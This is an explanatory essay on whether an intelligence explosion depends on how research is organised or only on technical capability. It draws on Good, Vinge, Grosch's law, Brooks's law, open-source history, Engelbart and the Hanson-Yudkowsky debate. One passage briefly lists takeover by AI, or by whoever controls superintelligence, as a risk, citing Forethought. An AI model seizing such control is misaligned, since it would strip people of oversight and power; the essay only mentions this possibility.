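# Does an intelligence explosion depend on how research is organised, or only on technical capability?

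## The claim and what it could mean

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems so effectively that progress keeps accelerating. The idea is about sixty years old, but it has become a practical matter because the leading AI companies are now trying to automate their own research.

Until they succeed, people working in organisations do much of that research. "Research organisation" here means how people group, fund, direct and reward researchers, and how researchers share their findings or keep them secret. "Technical capability" means what the available machines, software and methods can do, whoever built them. One argument is that an intelligence explosion depends only on technical capability. On this view, machines that can improve themselves will do so, however the laboratory that built them was organised.

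That argument conflates two claims, one of which is much easier to defend than the other.

### Good's argument and the feedback loop

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the intelligence explosion its name. His reasoning fits into four steps:

1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent machine", which Good defined as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
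2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. The machine is therefore a better designer than the people who built it. Their best effort produced this machine, so a better designer should be able to produce a better one.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, and the same reasoning applies to it and to each of its successors.

Good left the fourth step, repetition, largely unstated. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes it as implicit in his passage. The philosopher David Chalmers makes it explicit when he introduces the idea, saying that each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines.

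Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow is stronger than his premises allow. A machine that could design a better successor would still need chips, electricity and someone to set it to work. Each improvement might also be smaller than the last or take longer, in which case the machines would keep improving without accelerating. Good also compared his machine with a single person, which matters for research organisation because large groups of people design modern computers, and a machine that outdoes each member of a group may not outdo the group. He thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but they did not.

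Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a current, less demanding version of the argument. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* defines the explosion as a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition doesn't require any machine to surpass every person at everything. In the loop they propose, AI systems get better and faster at AI research, which enlarges the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems.

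Loops like this are common in technology. Better computer chips run better chip-design tools, for instance, but nobody calls the result an explosion. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI might be different because of how much of the work it could take over. They also distinguish hardware improvements from software improvements, because the two loops run at different speeds. New chips depend on manufacturing and construction that typically take years, while a company can use an improved AI model for research almost immediately. They are therefore most concerned, in the near term, about an explosion through software alone.

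Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could stop the feedback loop from accelerating. First, further advances become harder to find, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Second, computing power ("compute") and training data may run short. Third, some tasks may resist automation. Fourth, some processes take time, such as training runs, which can last three months or more. They judge that automation could overcome these frictions, based on evidence they call preliminary and mixed. Duplicated work is most plainly connected with organisation, since a well-organised group avoids some of it.

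### Vinge's argument that competition makes it inevitable

Good's argument concerns what a sufficiently capable machine could do. It leaves open whether people will build one. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, supplied an answer. Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, and by "the Singularity" he meant the change in human affairs that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, a point past which existing models of the world stop working. (In mathematics the word has a narrower sense: a point in time at which a modelled quantity becomes infinite. The author of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do that.)

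Vinge's central claim is that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because of competition. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so large that laws or customs against the advance only ensure that someone else makes it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and was in "deadly fear" of it.

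Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity cannot happen. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted an estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the human brain, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe. If they were right, the hardware of the day might have been as much as ten orders of magnitude short. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off early in the 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work needed to sustain it, and the runaway would never begin.

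If the Singularity is possible, though, Vinge's argument supports the conclusion that it will happen at some point, but not when. He did say he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, but he based those dates on the trend in computer hardware, not on competition. The argument also implies that organisation affects who reaches it first, because a country that bans the research loses the lead to one that does not.

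Vinge's argument also depends on how research is organised. Competition defeats a ban only if several rivals can do the research and none can stop the others. That has been a fair description of the world so far, but a different arrangement, such as a single authority able to enforce a ban everywhere, would remove the "someone else" on whom Vinge relies. He thought such an arrangement hopeless, but that is a judgement about politics and does not follow from the technology.

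Vinge also thought that human choices mattered. He compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and wrote that people have the freedom to "establish initial conditions" and so make the outcome less harmful.

### A strong claim and a weak claim

The view that organisation is irrelevant goes further than Good or Vinge did, and it is best treated as an argument without an author. It draws on two comparisons from computing, one about the number of large machines and one about the way people build software. Whatever those comparisons are worth, the view itself comes in two versions:

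- **The strong claim:** research organisation changes neither whether an intelligence explosion happens nor when.
- **The weak claim:** research organisation matters only through the technical capability it produces, and makes no further difference once that capability exists.

The weak claim allows organisation to matter a great deal on the way to a given capability. The strong claim does not.

Neither version covers who would control an intelligence explosion, which needs to be asked separately. An explosion could happen on the same date and at the same speed whether a company, an army, an international body or nobody controlled it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, another Forethought paper, lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence separately from takeover by AI as a risk. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest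 military lead into a decisive one.

The history of computing shows that these questions can have different answers, because a technology can help improve itself without concentrating power in one place. In *Total Nano Domination*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) noted that people routinely used computers to build better computing tools, yet no person, group or country compounded a lead in computing power and took over the world. He worried that a later technology might spread less evenly, because a group that could make everything it needed could keep all its gains to itself.

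How research is organised might affect whether an intelligence explosion happens, when it happens, and who controls it. Evidence on one of these is often weak evidence on the others.

### Two laboratories, five years apart

A hypothetical case shows how the two claims differ. Two laboratories have the same chips, equally able staff and access to the same published research. One is well run. Its teams know what the others have tried, and its managers drop failing projects early. In the other, teams repeat each other's failed experiments and good ideas wait months for approval. In 2030, the well-run laboratory completes an AI system that can do AI research. The badly run one completes the same system in 2035.

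The strong claim is wrong about timing in this case. If each laboratory were the only one in the world, the quality of its organisation would move the start of any explosion by five years.

The weak claim still holds, because the two systems are the same program with the same abilities. If they have equal compute and the same instructions, any acceleration that follows from one will follow from the other, however the work of writing the program was organised. But their compute might not be equal. The world would probably have many more chips by 2035, so the later system might set off a faster acceleration than the earlier one. This is consistent with the weak claim, which counts available machines as part of technical capability, but it means that a delay can change how an explosion unfolds as well as when it starts.

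A defender of the strong claim can fairly object that laboratories have rivals. Suppose a third laboratory is six months behind the well-run one. If the well-run laboratory falls into disorder, the system is delayed by six months rather than five years, because the rival finishes first. The competition Vinge describes therefore limits the effect of any single laboratory's organisation to the gap between the leader and its closest rival. With many close rivals, that gap could be very small.

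The objection does not fully rescue the strong claim, because rivals make up for each other's faults only when those faults differ. If every laboratory keeps its results secret and so repeats the others' failures, or if all of them chase the same measure of success and neglect the same promising approach, there is no better-organised rival to move faster. The organisation of the whole field could therefore still affect when an intelligence explosion happens, even if the organisation of one company could not. A defender of the strong claim would have to show that the field's organisation does not affect the timing either, which is a far more ambitious claim than saying that a rival would make up for one company's faults.

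The example cannot show whether organisation affects if an explosion happens at all, because it assumes that both laboratories succeed. Organisation could affect this if the feedback loop were close to the point at which it either accelerates or dies away, a possibility that growth models make precise. In the example, organisation does affect who controls the system, because the owners of the well-run laboratory have it for five years before anyone else does. The weak claim is plausible as a claim about the speed of progress, but knowing what a system can do is not enough to know who owns it.

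### When organisation counts as capability

The weak claim has a different weakness. It can become true by definition.

Chan and colleagues define software advances as improvements to the data, algorithms, code and processes of AI research, including "improved research management and operations". This is reasonable for their purpose, since they want to know how fast AI can progress without better hardware, and better management is one way to get more out of the same chips. But if the same list is used to define technical capability, every benefit of good organisation counts as a gain in capability, and the claim that organisation matters only through capability becomes true by definition.

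Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* already blurred the boundary between organisation and technical capability by including better organisation among the routes to superhuman intelligence. One project it says could lead towards the Singularity is using computer networks to build human teams that are "more effective than their component members". Vinge imagined something like new rules of order for such teams, which would keep a group's attention on its task and separate each member's expertise from questions of ego. He also thought that the internet, as a combination of people and machines, might bring about the Singularity before anything else did.

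The forum post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* goes further and treats an organisation as an intelligent entity in its own right, whose computing power consists of its members' brains and, in some cases, warehouses of computers. It adds that many organisations are already good at AI research. If this view is right, it makes little sense to ask whether organisation or capability drives an intelligence explosion.

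To test the weak claim, we have to distinguish technical capability from organisation. One workable test is to imagine giving the badly run laboratory a copy of every chip, program, dataset and technical paper that the well-run laboratory has. Whatever it gains from the copies is technical capability. If it still progresses more slowly, the remaining difference is organisation, meaning who decides, what earns a promotion and whether people report failures.

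Some cases are still hard to classify. A program that divides work among a thousand AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools) counts as capability because it is easy to copy, even though it does a manager's job. Whether to use or overrule the program is still a matter of organisation.

### When people do the research and when AI systems do it

The awkward case becomes normal as AI systems take over the research. Good already distinguished two periods. In the first, people would build the first ultraintelligent machine, which he expected to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. In the second, ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, on principles he declined to guess.

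The organisation of human researchers can matter most in the first period, because their work determines when the first such machine arrives. In the second period it might seem to stop mattering. This suggests a more modest version of the irrelevance view, in which human organisation affects when an explosion begins but has little effect on its course afterwards.

In practice, no clear line separates the periods. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range, from people doing almost all the work of building the next AI system to AI doing all of it. Current practice is somewhere in that range and changing quickly. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.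 People were still more closely involved in most of the work, so how they were organised could still affect it.

Full automation would not remove the problem of organisation either. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at AI research, at running costs like today's, a single leading developer would have enough compute for the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. A million agents can repeat each other's experiments just as people can, and they would have to share a limited supply of chips to run them on. Two companies with identical agents and chips could progress at different speeds because one divided the work better. If the agents worked out the best division for themselves, this difference would disappear and the weak claim would hold. Otherwise, organisation would still matter after the capability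 existed, and the weak claim would be false.

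## Two comparisons from computing: the number of large machines and the way software is built

Someone who thinks organisation is irrelevant to an intelligence explosion can point to two comparisons from computing. Experts expected a country to need only a handful of large computers, but it went on to use thousands of smaller ones. Closed companies and open groups of volunteers both learned to write good software. They can argue that computing advanced under all of these arrangements, and that an intelligence explosion would too. This argument has some merit, but in both cases the arrangement affected how much the work cost and how long it took.

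### Estimates of how many computers a country needs

The best-known estimate is probably apocryphal. Thomas J. Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was "a world market for maybe five computers". No speech or document supports the attribution, according to Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015). Fred Shapiro, in *Our Daily Bleg*, could trace the remark no further back than a 1981 book of mistaken predictions. Shapiro quotes IBM's explanation that people misunderstood something Watson's son told shareholders in April 1953. The company had taken its plans for one model, the IBM 701, to about twenty possible customers, expecting five orders, and received eighteen.

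Douglas Hartree did make an estimate of this kind. He was a Cambridge physicist who had built Britain's first differential analysers, mechanical machines for solving equations, and few people in the country knew more about computing. According to Simon Lavington's *Early British Computers* (1980), Hartree told a salesman from the engineering firm Ferranti in September 1951 that Cambridge, Manchester and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) each had a computer. He supposed Scotland ought to have one too, "but that's about all". Lord Bowden, who had joined Ferranti in 1950, told what is probably the same story in a 1969 lecture. In his version, quoted in Landau's *Three digital computers* (2008), the three machines could do every calculation the country would ever need. A fuller text in Aldermary's *Vannevar Bush, Douglas Hartree, Jack Howlett* adds that nobody else would need a machine or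 be able to afford one.

Britain had about 220 commercially produced computers by 1960 and about 6,500 a decade later. Hartree seems to have been counting only the calculations that scientists wanted done at 1951 prices. But the catering company J. Lyons had already adapted the Cambridge design for office work, and its machine was doing regular clerical jobs by November 1951, two months after Hartree's remark. The spread of computers therefore changed what people used them for, as well as moving existing calculation from a few big machines to many small ones.

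Britain also came close to relying on a single national computer. Sir Charles Darwin, the director of the National Physical Laboratory, probably saw the laboratory's planned machine, the Automatic Computing Engine, as that computer. Alan Turing gave the laboratory a full design in February 1946. Darwin opposed a grant for a separate machine at Manchester, arguing that Turing's would be enough for the country, but Hartree recommended the grant and Manchester received it.

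By 1947 the national plan had failed, largely because of problems with staff, contracts and personalities. The NPL could not build the machine alone. The Post Office had engineers with the right skills, but it needed them to repair the telephone system after the war. F. C. Williams, who was developing a promising form of computer memory, turned down a contract. As Lavington explains, Williams did not need the money, the terms looked restrictive, and neither Turing's design nor his personality suited the way Williams worked. Talks with the Cambridge group ended for much the same reasons.

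Lavington thinks it quite likely that the Post Office or the NPL would have finished such a computer by 1948 if personalities and resources had been different. The NPL's pilot machine ran its first program in May 1950, so poor organisation may have delayed the laboratory by about two years. The country as a whole was delayed less, because Cambridge had its own computer working in May 1949. As in the hypothetical case of the two laboratories, rivals limited the delay. They could do so partly because the field as a whole was well organised, with regular seminars at Cambridge that kept almost all the British teams in frequent contact.

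### Grosch's law and the price of computing power

There was also an economic reason to expect a few large machines. In 1953 the American computing specialist Herb Grosch proposed that computing power rises with the square of cost, a rule now named after him. The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) quotes his original wording, in which making a calculation ten times cheaper requires a machine a hundred times as fast. In his example, a multiplication on a desk calculator cost about four cents, while a big computer could do a million in an hour for $400, or twenty-five for a cent.

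Grosch's law can be written as P = kC², where P is a machine's power, C is its cost and k is a constant that depends on the technology of the day. If k is 1, one machine that costs 4 units gives 4² = 16 units of power, while four machines that cost 1 unit each give 4 units in total. A buyer with the same budget therefore gets four times as much computing power from one large machine as from four small ones.

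If that were true at every size, users would do best to pool their money and share the largest computer they could afford. British scientists did something like this in the 1960s. The Atlas computer cost £2.5 million and filled two floors of a building, and university departments could use it free for one day a week.

The evidence for the law was never very good. In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, Grosch recalled plotting it in 1949 or 1950 from a few "paltry points", some based on guesses about cost. He also conceded that the line kept fitting for decades partly because the industry used it to set prices. Kenneth Knight's study of computers from 1944 to 1967 produced an exponent close to Grosch's when he fitted all the years together, but The Shape of Code notes that the exponents for individual years are not close to it.

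Later studies found less and less advantage in large machines. Ein-Dor's *Grosch's law re-revisited* (1985) found that the law seemed to hold among computers of similar size and power but not between size classes. A reply, *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"*, concluded that the law no longer applied to minicomputers. Mendelson's *Economies of scale in computing* (1987) found no economies of scale, so twice the money bought roughly twice the power. Grosch still defended his law, arguing that a cheap, fast processor needed disks, printers and software before it could do real work, and that the law would hold again once the price of the whole system was counted.

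Microprocessors ended the cost advantage of owning one enormous machine. A microprocessor puts a computer's whole central processor on one chip, and a manufacturer that sells millions of identical chips can spread the design cost across all of them. By the early 1990s, machines built from these chips had driven mainframes and minicomputers from the market. Large buyers still get more for their money, but they now do so through bulk discounts and by sharing fixed costs across many ordinary processors.

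### Whether it matters where the processing happens

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online how suddenly advanced AI might transform the world. A reader commented that the number and size of the computers involved would not matter. The reader argued that because the economy is overwhelmingly parallel, a few fast machines are equivalent to many slow ones, and "processing is processing" whether it is centralised or distributed. The reader's example was the Apollo programme, in which hundreds of thousands of people worked on separate parts of one project.

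This is true of work that divides into independent pieces. In *Open the Future*, Cascio (2004) described Folding@Home, which uses volunteers' home computers to simulate how proteins fold. Each computer works on its own piece of the problem. Cascio wrote that thousands of cheap machines could get through the simulations far faster than expensive mainframes or supercomputers.

It is not true of work in which each step needs the result of the one before. The difference appears if each machine in the Grosch example has to do a job of 160 units, and a machine with 1 unit of power does 1 unit of work an hour.

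| | One machine with power 16 | Four machines with power 1 each | Sixteen machines with power 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total power | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Time if the work divides freely | 10 hours | 40 hours | 10 hours |
| Time if each step must wait for the last | 10 hours | 160 hours | 160 hours |

The sixteen small machines have as much power in total as the large one, and they match its speed when the work can be split among them. But a job whose steps must be done in order takes them sixteen times as long, because only one machine can work at a time. Most real jobs mix the two kinds of work, and under Amdahl's law, a standard result in computer design, the part that cannot be split limits the gain from adding machines.

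Small machines eventually overcame this handicap too, but only because each chip became fast; adding more slow chips could not have done it. *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS* (McCalpin, 1989) reproduces an October 1989 message in which Eugene Brooks of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote that the best microprocessors now beat supercomputers at scalar performance, meaning calculations on one item at a time.

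The reader's point about the economy is weaker when applied to an intelligence explosion. In Good's argument, each machine designs the next, so the generations have to come one after another. A laboratory can divide the work within a generation, but it cannot use the third machine to help design the second. Engineering has the same problem on a smaller scale. Epoch AI gives an example in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*: no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

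The history of large machines suggests that centralised and distributed computers can do the same calculations, and that relative prices, which can differ by a large factor, decide which is the better buy. For sequential work, the speed of each machine matters as well as their combined speed. This history is evidence about the timing of technical progress, but it has little bearing on whether an intelligence explosion happens at all. Because it concerns hardware, it also doesn't show whether groups of researchers behave like groups of computers.

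### What happens when a project adds people

Large development efforts often do worse than small ones. In the 1960s a small firm, Control Data, announced the 6600, then the most powerful computer in the world. Thomas Watson Jr., who was running IBM, complained that the laboratory that built it had only 34 people, "including the janitor", and that he could not understand how IBM's vast development effort had lost the lead to it. *Tom Watson and Seymour Cray quotes*, a message to a mailing list, traces this remark to Watson's memoir, so it is genuine, unlike the one about five computers.

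In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This is known as Brooks's law. New people need training, which takes up the time of those who already understand the project. Some of the work cannot be split among more people. Each person who joins is also one more person the others may have to coordinate with.

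The work of coordinating a team can grow much faster than the team itself. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225, so a team five times as large has about 27 times as many pairs.

Suppose every pair of team members has to talk for fifteen minutes a week, and everyone works forty hours. In a team of ten, each person spends 2¼ hours talking and has 37¾ left for other work. In a team of fifty, each person spends 12¼ hours talking and has 27¾ left. Five times as many people therefore do only about 3.7 times as much work. Beyond 81 people, each new member takes up more of the others' time than they contribute, so the total work done falls.

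Real projects avoid this by not having everyone talk to everyone. If the fifty people split into five teams of ten, and only the five team leaders talk across teams, the number of pairs drops from 1,225 to 235. Lemire (2012), in *You cannot scale creativity*, similarly recommends giving people different things to work on, keeping teams small and employing fewer managers. Brooks's law is a poor argument that organisation doesn't matter, because the same fifty programmers, with the same computers, can get much more or much less done depending on who has to talk to whom.

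Splitting people into teams also affects the design of what they build. In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway described what is now called Conway's law, that organisations tend to design systems whose structure copies their own lines of communication. In one of his examples, eight people had to write two compilers (programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run). Five people worked on one compiler, which ran in five phases, and three worked on the other, which ran in three.

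Conway's law makes it harder to separate organisation from technical capability. If a program's structure mirrors that of the team that built it, two laboratories might build different AI systems because their teams were organised differently. This is compatible with the weak claim, because anyone who copies the program also copies its structure, whatever caused it. But organisation can then affect which capability a laboratory reaches, as well as when.

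### Closed and open development

The programmer Eric Raymond gave the best-known account of the two ways of building software in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay he first presented in 1997. In the "cathedral" style, a small group works in private and releases a program when it is ready. In the "bazaar" style, developers release early and often, publish the source code (the text that programmers write) and accept corrections from anyone. Raymond's main example of a bazaar was Linux, an operating system that thousands of volunteers had helped write over the internet.

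Linux looks like a counterexample to Brooks's law. Raymond's explanation was that finding bugs is easy to divide among many people, because testers need to report only to a coordinator and not to each other. A thousand testers would have a thousand connections to the coordinator, but about half a million if they all talked to each other. Volunteers can test and improve a program that already runs, but Raymond doubted that a crowd could write one from nothing.

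Cascio made a related case for opening up the technologies that might lead to a singularity in Vinge's sense. He argued that the public would be safer with many people looking for flaws than with a few governments and companies working in secret. Like Vinge, he thought competition between nations would defeat any attempt at a ban. His argument is mainly about control, and he proposed openness as a way to spread the resulting power more widely.

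### Three proposals for building AI in the open

Yudkowsky was an early advocate of open development for AI, but he soon changed his mind. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) planned to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can repeatedly redesign itself. He wanted it by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that it would arrive before weapons based on nanotechnology. He thought a mind was too complicated for any one project with a realistic budget, so he proposed writing the core software as an open-source project and building an industry around it, as had happened with the Web. He argued that a brilliant new idea uses up a closed project's resources but attracts more programmers to an open one.

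After founding the Singularity Institute in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note that much of the plan was obsolete. The institute now intended to have a private research team design the seed AI instead of working in the open. He said he understood the problem better and that a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had thought. He kept the open plan as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder. He had also given up on running the finished program across the internet, partly because public or government opposition might stop it, and expected to rent a supercomputer instead.

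Yudkowsky thus chose how to organise the work according to how hard he thought it was. If a small team could do it, he did not need the crowd. This was a sensible way to choose, but the choice still mattered because he was working to a deadline, and the wrong one could have made him miss it. Nobody built a seed AI by 2010 using either plan, so the outcome does not show which would have been faster.

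In *The Open Source Singularity* (2005), Philip Dorrell thought that open-source development would outpace proprietary development. He used "singularity" for the accelerating feedback loop itself, and argued that the most promising loop in the short term was people and computers together improving software, including the tools for writing it. Anyone may change open-source code and combine it with other open-source code, whereas only the owner may change a proprietary program, so improvements should build on each other faster in the open. He concluded that people who wanted an open singularity should work on ordinary programming tools, which would do more to bring it closer than ambitious AI projects.

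Dorrell admitted that companies have more money to spend, because they can charge for what they make. He suspected that this advantage would shrink over time, because each new advance would take fewer resources as programming tools improved.

That prediction has two problems. Better tools save money for companies as well as volunteers, and companies can often use open-source tools in their own closed products, as Dorrell noted. More importantly, he assumed that programmers' time was the scarce resource. If progress also depends on large amounts of compute, better programming tools will not make up for a lack of it, and the leading AI companies can buy far more chips than a group of volunteers.

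His point about control is stronger. He argued that a proprietary singularity would probably take place inside one company and give it enormous wealth and power, while an open one would be available to anyone with a computer and an internet connection.

Keith Curtis, a former Microsoft programmer, went furthest in blaming organisation. In the Lifeboat Foundation's *H+ Conference and the Singularity Faster* (2010), he claimed that people could have built intelligent machines years earlier and that the remaining problems were "much more social than technical". He compared AI researchers to a thousand people who split into groups of five and write two hundred separate encyclopedias instead of all working on the same one. Computer vision alone had more than two hundred bodies of code, and none had enough contributors to become really good. Curtis wanted researchers to share free software and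 to write it in one language, Python.

He also argued that hardware was not the obstacle. In the Lifeboat Foundation's *Software and the Singularity*, he pointed out that nobody had a program that could recognise images reliably at any speed. If slow computers were the problem, someone should at least have had one that did it slowly.

Readers of the 2010 post objected to the encyclopedia comparison. One asked whether it was better for everyone to pursue the same failing approach or to try a hundred different ones, and brought up Japan's national AI project, which had committed to the programming language Prolog. Another asked who would choose the common code, and what would happen if they chose badly. Curtis replied that a shared language does not stop anyone from exploring new ideas, and that the Japanese project had evidently never attracted enough people.

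The objection is still a serious one. People already know how to write an encyclopedia, so two hundred separate attempts are mostly waste. In 2010, however, nobody knew how to make a computer see reliably. Merging the separate attempts at that would have avoided duplicated work but made it more likely that everyone would miss the right method.

Two years later, three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, a program that learns from examples. Curtis was right that the basic method had existed for years. The winners also relied on a shared public collection of more than a million labelled images, and AI researchers did later settle on Python and common libraries. But three people made the advance, not a hundred working on one body of code. They also needed powerful graphics processors to train the network, which exposes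 the flaw in Curtis's argument about slow programs. When a program has to learn its task, a shortage of compute can prevent anyone from finding the program at all.

Curtis was therefore wrong to treat the obstacle as mainly social, but the strong claim is wrong in the opposite direction. Operating systems are a better guide. Companies had been selling closed versions of Unix for years before volunteers began writing Linux in 1991, and Linux came to do much the same work. In that sense different arrangements reached the same capability, which is consistent with the weak claim. They did not reach it at the same time or at the same cost, and the volunteers had a finished system to imitate, which the first group to build a self-improving AI system would not have.

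## Arguments over whether single minds or organised groups produce the acceleration

Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer, set out to make a research group that would keep getting better at research, whereas the programmers who wrote Linux set out to make an operating system. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he proposed using computers to help people understand and solve complex problems. He treated a person's tools, language, working methods and training as one system and expected to improve all of them together. He also tied a brick to a pencil and tested how well people could write with it, to see what happens when one part of the system gets worse.

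Engelbart planned to give the new tools first to the team developing them. If the tools made the team better at its job, the next tools would be better and might arrive sooner, and the team would use those to make the ones after that. This is Good's feedback loop with a group of people in place of the machine. Better working methods were as much a part of the loop as better computers. *Historic Firsts*, a page from the Doug Engelbart Institute, describes his real aim as building a prototype of the organisation of the future, with technology in a supporting role.

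In 1968 Engelbart's team showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco hypertext, email, video conferencing and the first computer mouse most of them had seen. But the team did not get further and further ahead of the rest of the industry. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

### Hanson's test case

In 2008, forty years after the demonstration, Robin Hanson opened his debate with Yudkowsky by using Engelbart's team to test the idea that a small group could become dominant by improving itself. The debate fills most of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for the kind of intelligence explosion Yudkowsky expected. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes Yudkowsky's definition, which requires the increase in capability to be both fast (weeks or hours) and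 local (one AI leaves everything else far behind).

Hanson imagined a company named UberTool that picks a set of tools useful for improving one another, spends millions improving them, and keeps the results to itself. It continues until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that tools do often improve one another, but the resulting bursts of progress usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three such bursts in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

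Hanson thought Engelbart had come closer than anyone else to trying the plan. Engelbart understood very early that computers could improve the tools people use to build computers, knew in some detail what those tools would look like, and had a skilled team working on them for years. Yet Hanson wrote in *Friendly Teams* that the tools did not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools.

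Hanson doubted that Engelbart was held back by a missing idea. He did not think that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have made much difference to Engelbart. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that those usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He then asked why a small team of AI minds, or a single mind, should succeed where UberTool would fail.

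Engelbart's case is suggestive but inconclusive. He ran out of money, so nobody knows what another twenty years of work would have produced. Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart also never tried to keep his inventions secret or take over the industry.

### Why Engelbart's improvements did not build on each other

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart's team could not have taken over the world, but for a different reason. He thought the tools did not help with most of the work of thinking. Cutting and pasting text is much easier on a computer than on a typewriter, but most of the effort of writing goes into finding good sentences and good arguments. If Engelbart had overestimated the typewriter's share of the work by a factor of ten, a tool he expected to make people 20% more productive would have made them only 2% more productive.

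Hanson doubted that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that many tasks had sped up by far more than that, but that only gains that helped people make the next generation of tools mattered for this argument, which excludes gains such as typing letters faster.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that Engelbart's group made very little of the progress it relied on. It depended on other companies for its chips and electricity, and on other researchers for most advances in computing. If a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making it 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%.

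Both problems weakened the loop. Each improvement helped only a little with the work that led to further improvements, and most of that work happened outside the group. Yudkowsky gave the example of a 50% increase in productivity that leads to a further 10% and then a further 1%. Such gains soon run out and would not let a small group outrun a world with a thousand times as many people.

### The factor k

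Yudkowsky measured the strength of the loop with a number, k, borrowed from nuclear physics. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In self-improvement, each improvement can cause further improvement, and k is the size of that further improvement relative to the original.

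If the first gain is g and k stays the same, the next gain is kg, the one after that is k²g, and so on. The total is

g + kg + k²g + k³g + …

When k is below 1, the gains add up to g/(1 − k), where g is the first gain. At k = 0.2, the total is 1.25 times the first gain. When k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. The table shows what follows from a first gain of 10%, with every gain given as a percentage of the starting level.

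| k | First gain | Second | Third | Fourth | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.08% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9% | 8.1% | 7.3% | 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | No limit |
| 1.1 | 10% | 11% | 12.1% | 13.3% | No limit |

Yudkowsky's example in *Recursion Magic* is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. Suppose it runs on its own code and becomes 20% faster. It can now search for more improvements in the same time, so a second run might bring the total to 24% and a third to 24.8%. The total never passes 25%, because each run adds only a fifth as much as the one before (k = 0.2).

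With a k of exactly 1, improvement can continue without limit, but each gain is only as big as the last. This is not enough for an explosion, because progress accelerates only if the gains also come more quickly. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the importance of the time between gains with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled about every two minutes. It was this slow because the reaction could not sustain itself without the small fraction of neutrons that came out after a delay. With the same k and no need for the delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

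Removing people from the loop does not guarantee that each improvement will lead to many more. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that followed rules of thumb and could rewrite them, including its rules for rewriting rules. It designed a fleet that won a war-game championship, although it had never played against a person. But its changes to itself led to fewer and fewer useful new changes, even though Lenat stepped in to prune its rules, and eventually it stopped improving. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a case with a person still in the loop, in which the computer mouse raised the IQ of its inventor, Douglas Engelbart, by one point with every click. That might have started an explosion, because it would have improved the thinking that went into Engelbart's next invention.

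Nobody in the debate could measure k for a real industry. Yudkowsky guessed that Intel would not slow down very much if its engineers had to use ten-year-old computers. A reader who had worked there replied that the company relied heavily on simulations, and that chip design time would change roughly in proportion to the computing power available. But the reader assumed that faster computers would not speed up the development of new manufacturing processes, because much of that work is physical experiments. Yudkowsky said he had not known how much Intel depended on simulation.

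By 2013 Yudkowsky was describing three possible outcomes. If k is below 1, AI research fizzles, perhaps because each advance takes far more effort than the last. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy, roughly the view he attributed to Hanson. If k is well above 1 and the gains come quickly, there is an intelligence explosion.

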